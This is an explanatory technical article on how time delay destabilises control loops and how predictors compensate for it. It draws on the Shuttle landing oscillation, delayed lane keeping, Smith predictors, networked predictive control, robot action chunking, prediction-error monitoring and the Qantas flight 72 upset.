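A pilot-induced oscillation is an unwanted swinging of an aircraft sustained by the pilot's own corrections. The prototype Space Shuttle orbiter had one in October 1977, on the last of five gliding test flights. *Simulator Study of the Effect of Control-System Time Delays* (Riley and Miller, 1980) reports that this was the only one of the five flights to land on a concrete runway, and that the pilot was supposed to touch down at a particular spot. The orbiter came in too high and too fast. As the pilot worked the pitch control to reach the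 spot, the nose began to swing up and down, and the control surfaces moved at their maximum rate. When one wheel touched first, the orbiter rolled. The computer was giving priority to pitch commands, so the pilot's roll commands had no effect for nearly 0.8 seconds, and a second oscillation began in roll. Both oscillations stopped when the pilot let go of the stick.

Smith (1981), in *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, examined oscillations that lasted more than 12 seconds in total. The pilot was moving the stick back and forth about once every two seconds, and the control system may have added up to 0.38 seconds of delay, which is a lag of 68° at that frequency. Smith calculated that the rate limit on the control surfaces could add about 50° more. In his calculations, a delay of 0.1 seconds at least halved the strength of pilot response needed to start an oscillation.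 This may explain why pilots had rated the same controls as good after the first four landings, on a dry lakebed, because a pilot makes larger and quicker corrections when aiming for an exact spot.

Riley and Miller tested delay separately. Two astronauts, two research pilots and an engineer flew a simulated orbiter behind a target aircraft, a task known to bring out such oscillations. The simulation had no rate limits and almost no delay of its own, so Riley and Miller added delay to the stick signals. Oscillations appeared when the added delay was close to the real orbiter's, became more common with more delay and disappeared with less. Delay alone was therefore enough to cause them in the simulator. On the actual flight, delay acted together with the rate limits, and analysts of the flight records considered the blocked roll commands the main cause of the oscillation in roll. Powers describes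 in *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities* how NASA later made the landing task easier and added a filter to the stick signals to reduce any oscillation.

Letting go worked because it took the pilot out of the loop and the flight computers kept the orbiter steady. A remote driver whose car is weaving can't safely let go unless an onboard system can take over the steering.

### Lane keeping over a delayed link

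A recent simulation shows how quickly delay can ruin a car's steering. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) ran a simulated car at a target speed of 30 km/h. Its camera images went over a wireless link to a second computer, where a fixed program, not a person, found the lane markings and sent steering commands back. Khalil and Kwon added constant delays in one or both directions, without jitter or data loss, and made 30 runs in each of six conditions. The totals below include the link's own delays of about 62 ms for video and 8 to 10 ms for commands.

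| Added video delay, one-way (ms) | Added command delay, one-way (ms) | Measured total in both directions (ms) | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 70 | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| 75 | 0 | about 145 | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| 150 | 0 | about 220 | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| 225 | 0 | about 295 | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| 150 | 75 | about 295 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| 225 | 100 | about 395 | 3 of 30 (10%) |

As the delay increased, the car began to overshoot and weave, first in curves. The biggest drop in completed runs came between 75 and 150 ms of added delay, and half the runs failed at 150 ms. The further drop from 15 completed runs to 11 could easily be chance. Khalil and Kwon summarise the result as a collapse from 100% completion to below 50% between 150 and 225 ms of one-way video delay, which is later than their counts show. The study shows a steep decline but doesn't locate a precise threshold.

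Adding command delay lowered the completion rate at both levels of video delay, from 50% to 30% and from 37% to 10%. In the simple loop, only the total delay matters, wherever it arises. The two conditions with a total delay of about 295 ms support this, with 11 successful runs in one and 9 in the other.

These numbers are specific to this program. Even without added delay, the car's sideways error was more than about 2.3 m for 5% of the time, which is poor for lane keeping, and a better controller might tolerate more delay. A human driver would add their own reaction time but could also slow down or look further ahead. People do have trouble with delays of this size. In *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which a 170 ms delay made driving at 55 mph (about 90 km/h) significantly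 worse. Khalil and Kwon did not test higher speeds. A given turn of the wheel moves a faster car sideways more quickly, which has the same effect as raising the gain. Unless the controller steers more gently to compensate, a delay that is harmless at 30 km/h can make the car weave at 60 km/h.

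## How do controllers predict around a delay?

Lowering the gain can keep a delayed loop stable, but it also makes every correction slower. A controller with a model of the machine can instead calculate what its past commands should have done to the machine by now, and base its corrections on that predicted state rather than on the last measurement.

### The Smith predictor

The best-known method of this kind dates from 1957 and carries the name of its inventor, Otto J. M. Smith (not the Smith who analysed the Shuttle's oscillations). A Smith predictor runs a model of the machine twice, once without the delay and once with it, and feeds both copies every command that goes to the real machine. It then repeats four steps:

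1. Take the latest measurement, which shows the machine as it was one delay ago.
2. Subtract the output of the delayed model. The remainder is whatever the model failed to predict.
3. Add this remainder to the output of the model without the delay.
4. Calculate the next command from the sum, as if it were an up-to-date measurement.

With $y$ for the measurement, $y_n$ for the delayed model and $y_0$ for the undelayed one, the controller works from

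$$y_f = y_0 + (y - y_n).$$

Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, derives what this does to the loop. In control notation, each component multiplies the signal that passes through it. Let $G$ stand for the machine, $T$ for the delay, $K$ for the controller, $R$ for the target and $Y$ for the output. Without a predictor,

$$\frac{Y}{R}=\frac{KGT}{1+KGT}.$$

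The denominator determines whether the loop is stable, and the delay appears in it. If the model is perfect, however, the measurement and the delayed model agree, and step 2 leaves nothing. The controller then works only from the undelayed model's output, $GU$, where $U$ is the command. So $U=K(R-GU)$, and

$$\frac{Y}{R}=\frac{KG}{1+KG}\,T.$$

The delay is now outside the feedback loop, so the designer can choose the gain as if there were no delay. The output still follows the target late.

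In the lane-keeping example, a controller with a gain of 3 per second and a half-second delay swung the car 10 cm past the centre and then back almost as far. With a perfect Smith predictor, the distance from the centre shrinks as $10e^{-3t}$ cm. The car is 3.7 cm away after a third of a second and 0.5 cm away after one second, and it never overshoots. This result requires both an accurate delay value and an accurate model of the car, as *Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL. A tutorial and manual* (2023) stresses.

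### Why the original form fails on diverging machines

The Smith predictor never resets its model to match the real machine. Suppose both diverge at a rate $p$ and receive the same command $u$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=px+u,\qquad \frac{dx_0}{dt}=px_0+u.$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap between them, $g=x-x_0$, grows as $e^{pt}$ whatever the command is. The controller works from $y_f=x_0(t)+g(t-\tau)$, and a gain above $p$ brings this signal to zero. The machine itself is then at

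$$x(t)=g(t)-g(t-\tau)=\left(1-e^{-p\tau}\right)g(t),$$

which keeps growing. Take a divergence rate of 3 per second, a delay of 0.25 seconds and an initial gap of 1 mm. The machine is about 1 cm from its target after one second and 21 cm after two, while the signal that the controller is correcting has settled at zero.

The car in its lane avoids this problem because its $p$ is zero. It doesn't diverge, so the gap stays constant and cancels out. Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg (2022) reach the same conclusion by a different argument in *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay*. They show that the original Smith predictor cannot stabilise an unstable machine. The only exception is a machine that adds up its commands, as the car does with its sideways speed.

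Wafi's simulations seem to contradict this, because the Smith predictor kept a diverging valve-controlled process on target at each of the delays shown. But errors in that process took about 108 seconds to double, and Wafi warns that a finite run does not guarantee stability, because a diverging motion inside the system may not appear in the equations for the output. Wafi's stability theorem excludes diverging processes.

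The same limit has come up in neuroscience. Visual feedback takes about 110 to 160 ms to reach a person's muscles, and some researchers have proposed that the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, compensates for this delay as a Smith predictor does. Cao and colleagues accept this as a possible account of reaching for an object but reject it for balance, because a standing body tends to fall away from upright much as a balanced stick does.

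*From classical to Networked Control* (2020) describes a later version of the method for packet networks. It adds a filter, which the designer chooses so that the predictions stay stable even if the model of the machine is unstable.

### Predictor feedback

Predictor feedback starts again from each new measurement. The controller takes the measured state, which is one delay old, and integrates the model forward to the present, using the commands it has sent in the meantime. For the diverging machine above, the estimate is

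$$\hat{x}(t)=e^{p\tau}x(t-\tau)+\int_{t-\tau}^{t}e^{p(t-s)}u(s)\,ds.$$

The first term is the state the machine would have reached without any commands, and the second adds the effect of each command since the measurement. The controller then applies its gain to $\hat{x}$. If part of the delay lies between the controller and the machine, the calculation continues to the moment the next command will take effect.

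If a half-second-old image shows the car 10 cm to the right, and the commands since then add up to 7 cm of movement to the left, a controller using predictor feedback corrects the remaining 3 cm. A Smith predictor would give the same answer here. The two methods differ when the machine diverges, because predictor feedback runs its model for only one delay at a time, so the gap between model and machine has only that long to grow.

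Without prediction, only gains between 3 and about 4.5 per second stabilise the diverging machine. With exact prediction, any gain above 3 per second works in theory, however long the delay. In practice, the factor $e^{p\tau}$ also multiplies any measurement error, so a delay of 1.5 seconds turns an error of 1 mm into 9 cm.

A small change in a controller's design can determine whether it can stabilise an unstable machine. Cao and colleagues began with a standard estimator, which keeps correcting its estimate of the machine's state from delayed measurements and can stabilise an unstable machine. When they split the estimator into separate parts for commands and measurements, it closely resembled a Smith predictor and could no longer stabilise most unstable machines.

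### Networked predictive control

So far, the delay has been constant and every command has arrived. On a real network, delays vary and packets get lost. In 1998, Alberto Bemporad proposed sending the machine a whole sequence of future commands at a time, so that it has something to carry out if the next packet is late. Beger, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Delay Compensation in Networked Predictive Control*, use a recent version of this idea, which works as follows:

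1. The machine sends a measurement marked with the time.
2. The controller predicts the machine's state a fixed number of steps after that time. This number is the delay bound. The prediction uses the commands that the controller expects the machine to carry out in between.
3. Starting from the predicted state, the controller calculates the best sequence of commands for the next several steps, within the machine's limits.
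4. It sends the whole sequence, marked with a starting time and an identifier.
5. The machine stores the sequence until the starting time and carries out the first command. If no newer sequence is ready for the next step, it goes on to the second command, then the third. If it reaches the end, it switches to a simple control rule of its own.

Storing early packets until their starting time makes a varying delay constant, which removes the jitter. The machine discards packets that miss the bound.

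A lost packet causes a second problem. The controller assumes that the machine is carrying out the new sequence when it is still working through the old one. The next prediction therefore starts from commands that the machine never executed, and in the worst case the loop becomes unstable. The identifiers reveal the mismatch, so the machine discards the inconsistent packet and returns to its last consistent sequence, which it follows without feedback until a corrected sequence arrives. The machine then notifies the controller that the correction has arrived, but the controller may keep sending corrections until it receives that message.

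The choice of delay bound involves a compromise. A long bound means predicting further ahead, with larger errors, and a short one means discarding more packets and recovering more often. If a fraction $q$ of packets misses the bound, Beger and colleagues' model gives the share of time in normal operation as

$$\frac{(1-q)^2}{1+2q}.$$

When 5% of packets are late, the loop spends 18% of its time recovering, and when 20% are late, it spends 54%. Even a small share of late packets adds a lot of recovery time because each recovery requires several successful messages.

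Beger and colleagues estimate the error in normal operation and during recovery, weight each error by the time spent in that state, and pick the bound with the lowest total. They tested this on a simulated weight on a spring, with a new command every 50 ms. The method gave a bound of four steps, or 200 ms round-trip, which also had the lowest average position error over 100 runs. Neighbouring values were nearly as good, so a designer need not find the exact optimum. In a second test, delays became longer after three seconds, and the best bound rose from four steps to seven. Changing the bound at that moment gave better results than keeping either value throughout.

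These results are for a simple machine that does not diverge, with a known distribution of delays. The simulated controller also changed its bound at exactly the right moment, whereas a real one would first have to detect that the network had slowed.

### Holding or extrapolating the last value

A robot that copies a person's hand movements has no model of what the person will do next. The simplest way to fill a gap between messages is to hold the last value received. The robot can also extrapolate, usually along a straight line through the last two values.

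Luna-Zempoalteca, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperated Haircutting with Delay Compensation and Passivity-Based Control for Unilateral Internet Teleoperation*, compared these methods using delays from a real Internet connection. An operator in Mexico moved a marker in front of a phone camera, and a robot arm in Finland reproduced the movement over a mannequin's head. The operator's side sent about 19 positions a second, and the one-way delays were as follows:

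| Measure | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| Median packet | 55 ms |
| Mean packet | 101 ms |
| 95th percentile | 135 ms |
| Slowest packet | 2,298 ms |
| Maximum effective delay | 543 ms |

The effective delay is the age of the newest data the robot has at a given moment. It grows by one second every second until a newer packet arrives, then drops. Its maximum was far below the slowest packet's delay because newer packets overtook the slow ones. The effective delay is more useful for control than the average packet delay, which gives little idea of it.

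The absolute delays are probably too low. The fastest packet supposedly took 25 ms, but even light in a vacuum needs at least about 28 ms to cover the distance, and light in optical fibre needs more than 40 ms. The clocks at the two ends were therefore probably not synchronised. A constant offset between them would not affect the differences in delay between packets.

About 4.8% of packets took longer than 150 ms, and the worst delays occurred together in a single disruption about 17 seconds into the session. Beger and colleagues' formula assumes that packet delays are independent, so it would underestimate how long an outage can last on a link like this one.

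If the operator's hand keeps moving steadily at 20 cm/s, extrapolation keeps up with it, but holding the last position for 543 ms leaves the robot 11 cm behind. If the hand stops just after the last packet, holding is correct and extrapolation carries the robot 11 cm too far.

In Luna-Zempoalteca and colleagues' comparison, extrapolation did worse than holding. With a conventional controller, its typical position error was 5.7 mm, compared with 3.8 mm for holding, and its peak speed command was twice as high. The extrapolated path overshot during the disruption, and the robot had to chase it. A filter that blended each new position with earlier ones did slightly better than holding, at 3.7 mm, and lowered the peak commands, although it predicts nothing and adds a little lag. These results all come from one recorded session with one major disruption. The errors also appear to measure how closely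 the robot followed the reconstructed path, not its distance from the operator's hand, which matters more to the person getting the haircut.

Extrapolation can still help with objects that keep moving in the same direction. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments*, simulated a robot arm that had to dodge a ball launched towards it at 0.5 to 3.5 m/s. Their program estimated the obstacle's velocity from two successive camera frames and moved its last known position forward at that velocity. They ran the same 1,000 launches with and without extrapolation at each delay:

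| One-way delay in obstacle data (ms) | Collisions without extrapolation | Collisions with extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2% | 17.3% |
| 100 | 25.3% | 19.4% |
| 150 | 26.5% | 19.9% |

Extrapolation prevented more collisions as the delay grew, but the ball still hit the end of the arm in almost a fifth of the runs. Extrapolation could also place the ball on the far side of the arm, and the program then steered the arm towards the real ball. With no delay, this happened in 20% of runs. A rule that stops the predicted position short of the arm reduced this to 0.1% but hardly changed the number of collisions.

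### Robots that commit to a short run of actions

Vision-language-action models usually produce a run of actions, called a chunk, from each image. If the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still moving, the robot doesn't have to pause, but the two chunks may not fit together. For example, the old chunk may be taking the arm over an obstacle while the new one goes under it. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that both can be valid ways to continue, and that switching between them makes the arm jerk. Averaging the two may steer the arm into the obstacle.

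Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this with a procedure they call real-time chunking. The program starts computing the next chunk of actions while the robot is still moving, and estimates that this will take as long as the slowest recent computation. The robot will carry out the old chunk's actions during that time, so the program copies those actions into the start of the new chunk and freezes them. The model then fills in the rest, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture. The first actions it fills in stay close to the old plan, later ones can depart from it more, and the last few are entirely new. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

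Freezing these actions, like using identifiers in networked predictive control, is meant to make the new plan start from commands the machine will actually have executed. Tang and colleagues' controller, described earlier, does this with a simple form of predictor feedback, projecting the robot's own position forward before the model plans.

Black and colleagues tested their method on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. The model produced movement in one-second chunks, divided into 20 ms steps. A new chunk took about 120 ms to arrive, and the researchers added a further 100 or 200 ms in some trials. The 480 trials took 28 hours of robot time.

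With real-time chunking, the added delay did not measurably reduce how fast the robot got through its tasks. The robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower as the delay grew. It was still behind after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses, which shows that it also made more mistakes. Two versions that averaged overlapping chunks shook the arms so badly at both added delays that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

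The delay did so little harm partly because of the tasks. Shirts, pillows and dishes stay where they are for a third of a second, so an old image of them is still accurate. The robot could also try again after a mistake in every task except lighting a match. Black and colleagues also simulated 12 faster tasks, such as throwing and catching, in which their method performed better under delay than the alternatives. They describe walking robots as a more demanding case, which they have not tested on real hardware.

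### Disturbances that no measurement has shown yet

All these methods calculate the effects of commands or continue a movement that has already begun. A sudden gust of wind or a child stepping into the road is in neither record. For a Smith predictor with a perfect model, Wafi's equations give the response to a disturbance $D$ in the output as

$$\frac{Y}{D}=1-\frac{KG}{1+KG}\,T.$$

The second term, the correction, is zero until one full delay has passed. If a gust shifts the car 10 cm sideways, the car stays 10 cm off for the half-second delay before it starts to return. Predictor feedback does no better. In a steady crosswind that pushes the car 3 cm sideways each second, the predictor's estimate of the car's position leaves out the last half-second of drift and is wrong by 1.5 cm, unless the designer adds an estimate of the wind to the model.

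Some methods lengthen the time a controller takes to respond to a disturbance. With a delay bound of 200 ms, networked predictive control responds after 200 ms even if the network could have delivered the correction in 100 ms. In Black and colleagues' slowest trials, a new chunk took about 320 ms to arrive, so a robot whose camera has just missed a change may need two computations, or up to 640 ms, to react to it. A faster link or computer would shorten this wait, as would a sensor that detects the cause of a disturbance before it reaches the machine, but a better model of the robot would not.

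## What happens when the prediction is wrong?

A predictor uses a model of the machine, an estimate of the delay and a recent measurement, and any of these may be wrong. A remotely steered car may respond more strongly to the wheel than its model does, or the link may be slower than the predictor assumes. These two errors appear only when the steering changes. A bad measurement causes errors whatever the steering commands are. If the camera software mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking, the prediction starts from the wrong position even if the model is perfect. A correct prediction can also become wrong when a driver ahead decides to brake.

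### A wrong model or a wrong delay

A perfectly matched Smith predictor removes the delay from the part of the equation that determines stability. Wafi also derives what happens without a perfect match. Let $G$ and $T$ stand for the real machine and delay, and $G_n$ and $T_n$ for the predictor's versions of them. Then

$$\frac{Y}{R}=\frac{KGT}{1+KG_n+K\,(GT-G_nT_n)}.$$

The first two terms of the denominator describe a loop without delay. The last term, the mismatch, brings the real delay back into the loop. The controller $K$ multiplies this term, so a controller that reacts strongly also amplifies prediction errors. *Reduction-Based Robustness Analysis of Linear Predictor Feedback for Distributed Input Delays* (2015) shows that predictor feedback has the same weakness.

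In the lane-keeping example, the loop stays stable at any gain if the strength of the car's response differs from the model's prediction by a constant error below 100%. For example, it stays stable if every command moves the car sideways 20% faster than the model expects.

Errors in the delay are more dangerous. Suppose the real delay is 500 ms and the predictor assumes 425 ms. Whenever the command changes, the delayed model responds 75 ms before the car does, and the controller tries to correct the difference as if it were a real error. With the car 10 cm off centre and a gain of 3 per second, this false error peaks at 2 cm. With a gain of 20 per second, it reaches nearly 8 cm, and correcting it creates another false error one delay later. Solving the equation for three gains gives the range of assumed delays, around the true 500 ms, for which the loop is stable:

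| Gain (per second) | Assumed delays that keep the loop stable (ms) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 1,019 |
| 10 | 345 to 667 |
| 20 | 426 to 575 |

At the highest gain, an error of 15% in the assumed delay destabilises the loop. On the connection between Mexico and Finland described earlier, the 95th-percentile packet delay was 80 ms above the median. The table assumes a constant error, however, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect of jitter. Wafi's approach also yields a simpler rule, that this loop is stable whenever the gain multiplied by the delay error is less than 1. The rule is conservative, since at a gain of 20 it guarantees stability only for errors below 50 ms, while the loop tolerates about 74 ms.

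*Delay Compensated Control of the Stefan Problem and Robustness to Delay Mismatch* (2019) proves a similar trade-off for a melting process. The controller can tolerate any given delay error if its gain is low enough, and can use any given gain if the delay error is small enough. With moderate tuning, a wrong prediction may reduce performance only slightly. An example in *Computer Aided Control System Design for Time Delay Systems using MATLAB* (2020) shows a Smith predictor with an inaccurate model performing slightly worse than one with an exact model, but still better than an ordinary controller without prediction. A predictor therefore lets a designer raise the gain, but how far depends on how accurate the delay estimate is.

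A system can improve its delay estimate by replaying recorded commands through its model with different delays and keeping the delay that best fits the recorded response. Wafi shows that a gradual search converges on the true delay if it starts close enough, the model is otherwise exact and the commands vary enough. Data from a car driving straight ahead, for example, provide almost no information about its steering delay. Wafi also warns that this result does not prove that a controller will remain stable while it updates its delay estimate during operation.

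### How the error grows

Even in a stable loop, a prediction may be too far off for the decision that depends on it. A standard result, Grönwall's inequality, limits how large the error can become. Let $e_0$ be the error in the starting state and $h$ the horizon, which is how far ahead the predictor looks. If the model's rate of change is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the error at the end satisfies

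$$\|e(h)\|\le e^{Lh}\,\|e_0\|+\frac{\varepsilon}{L}\left(e^{Lh}-1\right).$$

Here $L$ limits how fast two slightly different states can move apart under the same commands. The first term is the starting error, from noise or bad data, magnified over the horizon. The second is the small error the model adds at every moment, magnified over the rest of the horizon. If $L$ is zero, nothing magnifies the errors and the limit is $\|e_0\|+\varepsilon h$.

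For the machine described earlier that diverges at 3 per second, $L$ is 3, and a starting error of 1 cm grows to 90 cm in 1.5 seconds. With an additional model error of 1 cm per second, the total error can reach 1.2 m. For the car in its lane, where $L$ is zero, the same two errors add up to at most 2.5 cm.

The formula gives an upper bound on the error, and the actual error may stay far below it. In a machine that settles by itself, the error can shrink even as the bound grows. The bound is also only as reliable as the designer's value for $\varepsilon$, which in traffic has to account for anything other drivers might do.

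Suppose the predictor assumes that the car ahead will keep its speed, but its driver brakes at 6 m/s². Over a network delay of 0.3 seconds, the prediction becomes wrong by 0.27 m in position and 1.8 m/s in speed. A remote driver looking at the predicted scene would hardly notice a car drawn 27 cm out of place. But if the remote driver takes another 1.2 seconds to react, the command takes effect 1.5 seconds after the braking began, when the errors have grown to 6.75 m and 9 m/s.

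The position error also understates the danger, because the cars keep closing until their speeds match. If both are travelling at 90 km/h and the second car brakes as hard as the first, it loses 7.5 m of its gap by starting 0.3 seconds late and 37.5 m by starting 1.5 seconds late. A prediction good enough to cover the network delay can therefore be useless over the time a person needs to respond. One response is to use robust safety filters, which choose commands that remain safe for every error up to an assumed limit, but they must leave much more room when the prediction covers a longer time.

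### Finding the error

A system detects prediction errors by comparing its predictions with the data that arrive later. The Smith predictor does this continuously by subtracting the output of its delayed model from the measurement. But the system can't detect an error until one full delay has passed, because the measurement that would reveal it takes that long to arrive.

Even when a prediction is wrong, the error may look small once the data arrive. Suppose measurements of the car ahead arrive 0.3 seconds late, and ten times a second the predictor restarts from the latest measured position and speed to predict 0.3 seconds ahead. If the car ahead brakes steadily, each prediction is off by 27 cm, because it starts from the newly reduced speed and is calculated as if the braking had stopped. An alarm set for an error of 50 cm would never sound. Restarting predictions too often can therefore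 hide a continuing movement, as happened before the fatal crash of an automated car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Engineers can catch small, persistent errors with a running total, a method called CUSUM. In this example, the monitor could subtract an allowance of 15 cm from each error, add the remainder to a total that never falls below zero, and sound an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The steady errors of 27 cm add 12 cm at every step. With a threshold of 30 cm, the alarm sounds 0.8 seconds after the car ahead starts braking, including the delay. With a threshold of 1 m, it sounds after 1.4 seconds, and the car ahead slows by another 3.6 m/s in the extra time. But two noisy measurements in a row that produce errors of 35 cm would set off the alarm with the 30 cm threshold and not with the 1 m threshold.

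In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) treat the detection of wrong predictions as a trade-off between two averages. One is the average delay between the start of abnormal errors and the alarm, for the least favourable starting moment. The other is the average time until a false alarm when nothing is wrong. Designers decide how rare false alarms must be, then look for the method that detects real changes soonest.

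The choice is harder because prediction errors can be high even when nothing abnormal is happening. In three sets of driving data, Guo and Su found that errors in normal traffic alternated between a low and a high level. The chance of switching at each step ranged from 15% for cars following one another on a highway to 91% in areas crowded with pedestrians. A monitor that treats every period of high error as a failure would raise constant false alarms, so Guo and Su's method compares the pattern in pairs of successive errors with the pattern in the training data.

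When tuned to catch 95% of abnormal cases, the monitor also flagged 24% of normal ones on highways and 39% on the least orderly city streets. The best older method tested flagged 36% and 51%. Even the monitor's lower rates are far too high to justify interrupting a driver at every alarm. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adjusts the alarm threshold to the current level of error, and reports faster detection than a single threshold with no more false alarms.

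Research papers often count detection delay in samples, which can make it sound shorter than it is. Three versions of CUSUM in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) had delays of 3, 5 and 8 samples. That is 0.3 to 0.8 seconds at ten samples a second, but 1.5 to 4 seconds at two samples a second. The way a monitor scores predictions can add to the delay. If it averages the error over a three-second forecast, as some common measures do, it has to wait three seconds for the complete score. A person who relies on the alarm can't begin to respond until it sounds.

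### Smooth output and hidden faults

A supervisor who watches raw data can often spot a fault because the picture freezes or the numbers jump. Prediction removes these signs. If a remote driver's link fails, a predictive display can keep moving the car ahead at its last known speed, and the scene will look like normal traffic. A machine working through a stored sequence of commands also keeps moving smoothly after the connection is lost. The supervisor then takes longer to notice the fault, while the prediction gets worse.

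A supervisor may not be able to detect a wrong prediction from the predictor's own uncertainty estimate. Guo and Su describe failures in which accuracy collapses but the forecasts still look plausible and the reported uncertainty does not rise. Displaying the age of the newest data and the size of recent prediction errors gives the supervisor some independent evidence of whether the predictions are reliable.

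Backup systems can hide faults in a similar way. An Airbus A330 has three units that measure its movement through the air. At the time of the accident below, the plane's flight computers could reject one of them for the rest of a flight without notifying the pilots.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an A330 carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down. It had been cruising at 37,000 feet in clear, calm weather. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the accident to a single faulty measuring unit and the method the flight computers used to filter its data.

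The computers needed the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers were designed to push the nose down before that happened. Each of the three units supplied its own value.

For most measurements, the computers used the middle one of the three values, which keeps out a single bad reading. They could not safely do so for the angle of attack, because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. In a sideslip, the two on the right could agree on a wrong value and outvote the correct one. The computers therefore followed a special procedure:

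1. In normal operation, use the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limit how fast this average may change.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 moves too far from the middle value of the three, ignore both and use the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the discrepancy lasts more than one second, reject the faulty unit for the rest of the flight and use the remaining two.
4. Otherwise, when the 1.2 seconds are over, accept the current average of sensors 1 and 2 once, without limiting the change or checking for a new spike. Then return to normal operation.

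The memorised value was a prediction that the angle would stay the same, and it was a good one over 1.2 seconds of steady cruise. The weakness was in step 4. If a brief spike started the 1.2-second period and a second spike was present when the period ended, the computers accepted the second spike as genuine. The limit on the rate of change then prolonged the error, because it let the false value return to normal only gradually.

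At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began to send occasional false values, marked as valid, among correct ones. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took manual control. During the next two minutes, the pilots received at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings, most of them false. The speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated, so the captain used other instruments. No message indicated a problem with the flight controls.

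At 12:42:27, two spikes 1.2 seconds apart got past the filter. The true angle was a little over 2°, the false one was 50.6°, and their average was about 26°. Two protective functions responded to the apparent stall and together moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10°. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

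The captain pulled back on the sidestick about a second after the pitch-down began, but Airbus calculated that the protective functions overrode the pilots' inputs for about 1.8 seconds. The strongest downward acceleration, 0.8 g, came about two seconds into the event. A faster reaction would therefore not have protected the passengers, because the captain's stick had no effect until most of the harm was done. The aircraft then responded normally, and the captain returned it to its assigned altitude after a descent of 690 feet.

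The aircraft pitched down again at 12:45:08. The captain pulled back promptly, and this time the inputs had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The pitch-down was weaker than the first, reaching 3.5° and losing 400 feet, partly because the computers had by then detected disagreements in their own calculations and switched off one of the two protective functions. The crew feared a third pitch-down, so they diverted to Learmonth on the coast of Western Australia and landed at 13:32.

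The pilots could have removed the cause by switching off the faulty unit's air data, but they had no reason to suspect the air data. An early message reported a fault in the part of unit 1 that tracks the aircraft's position and orientation, and called for changing the source of the captain's display. The warning about the air data did not appear until 13:13, almost half an hour after the second pitch-down.

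Some of this sequence is a reconstruction. The unit sent the angle of attack 16 times a second, but the flight recorder stored it only once a second, so nobody knows the exact timing of every spike. Airbus ran simulations to find spikes that would produce the recorded elevator movements. Two spikes explained the first event, but the second required at least four.

During development in the early 1990s, the designers considered two units failing together but did not fully consider frequent spikes from a single unit. Reviews, simulations and tests did not reveal the problem. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate within the certification limit for a failure of this severity. It also considered a worse outcome very unlikely, because the protective functions could not respond to such brief spikes close to the ground.

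Eight days after the accident, Airbus told operators that crews should switch off both parts of a unit if a similar fault message appeared. It revised the procedure twice over the next three months, the second time after another Qantas A330 had a similar fault without pitching down.

The permanent fix was new software. The computers still average sensors 1 and 2, but they no longer hold a memorised value for 1.2 seconds. They make further checks that the three values agree and monitor each one for oscillation (ATSB, 2011). If they find a problem with a unit, they reject its air data for the rest of the flight. Qantas had installed the first version on all its A330s by November 2009, and European regulators had certified the new software for all but one of the A330 and A340 models by the end of 2011.

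## What happens when a person operates a machine over a network?

People who control a machine over a slow link tend to stop steering it continuously. William Ferrell described the habit in 1965, in experiments with a remote manipulator, an arm that copies the movements of an operator's hand. The operators made a short movement, waited to see the result, then made the next. *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (Lim, Richter and colleagues, 2025) calls this "move and wait" strategy natural.

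Waiting after each move prevents oscillation, because each correction starts from an up-to-date picture of a machine that has stopped. But each wait adds a round trip, so eight moves over a link with a one-second round trip take about eight seconds longer, not counting the time the person takes to react to each new picture. The strategy also requires a machine that can stand still between moves, so it can work for an arm on a bench but not for a car in moving traffic.

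### Feeling a force that arrives late

Some remote manipulators let the operator feel what the tool touches. The tool copies the hand's movement, and motors in the handle reproduce the force on the tool. Suppose the tool is pressing on springy tissue of stiffness $k$, and the hand moves in and out by a distance $A$ at frequency $\omega$. With a round-trip delay $\tau$, the handle pushes back with the force that belonged to the hand's position $\tau$ seconds ago. On the way in, the hand meets the weak force from when the tool was shallower. On the way out, it gets the strong push from when the tool was deeper. In each cycle, the handle therefore gives the hand more energy than the hand put in, and the surplus is

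$$E=\pi kA^2\sin\omega\tau.$$

At one movement per second and a round-trip delay of 200 ms, the motors supply surplus energy of about six times what is needed to compress the tissue by $A$. If the operator's arm and the machine's friction don't absorb this surplus, the movement grows and the tool starts to hammer on the tissue.

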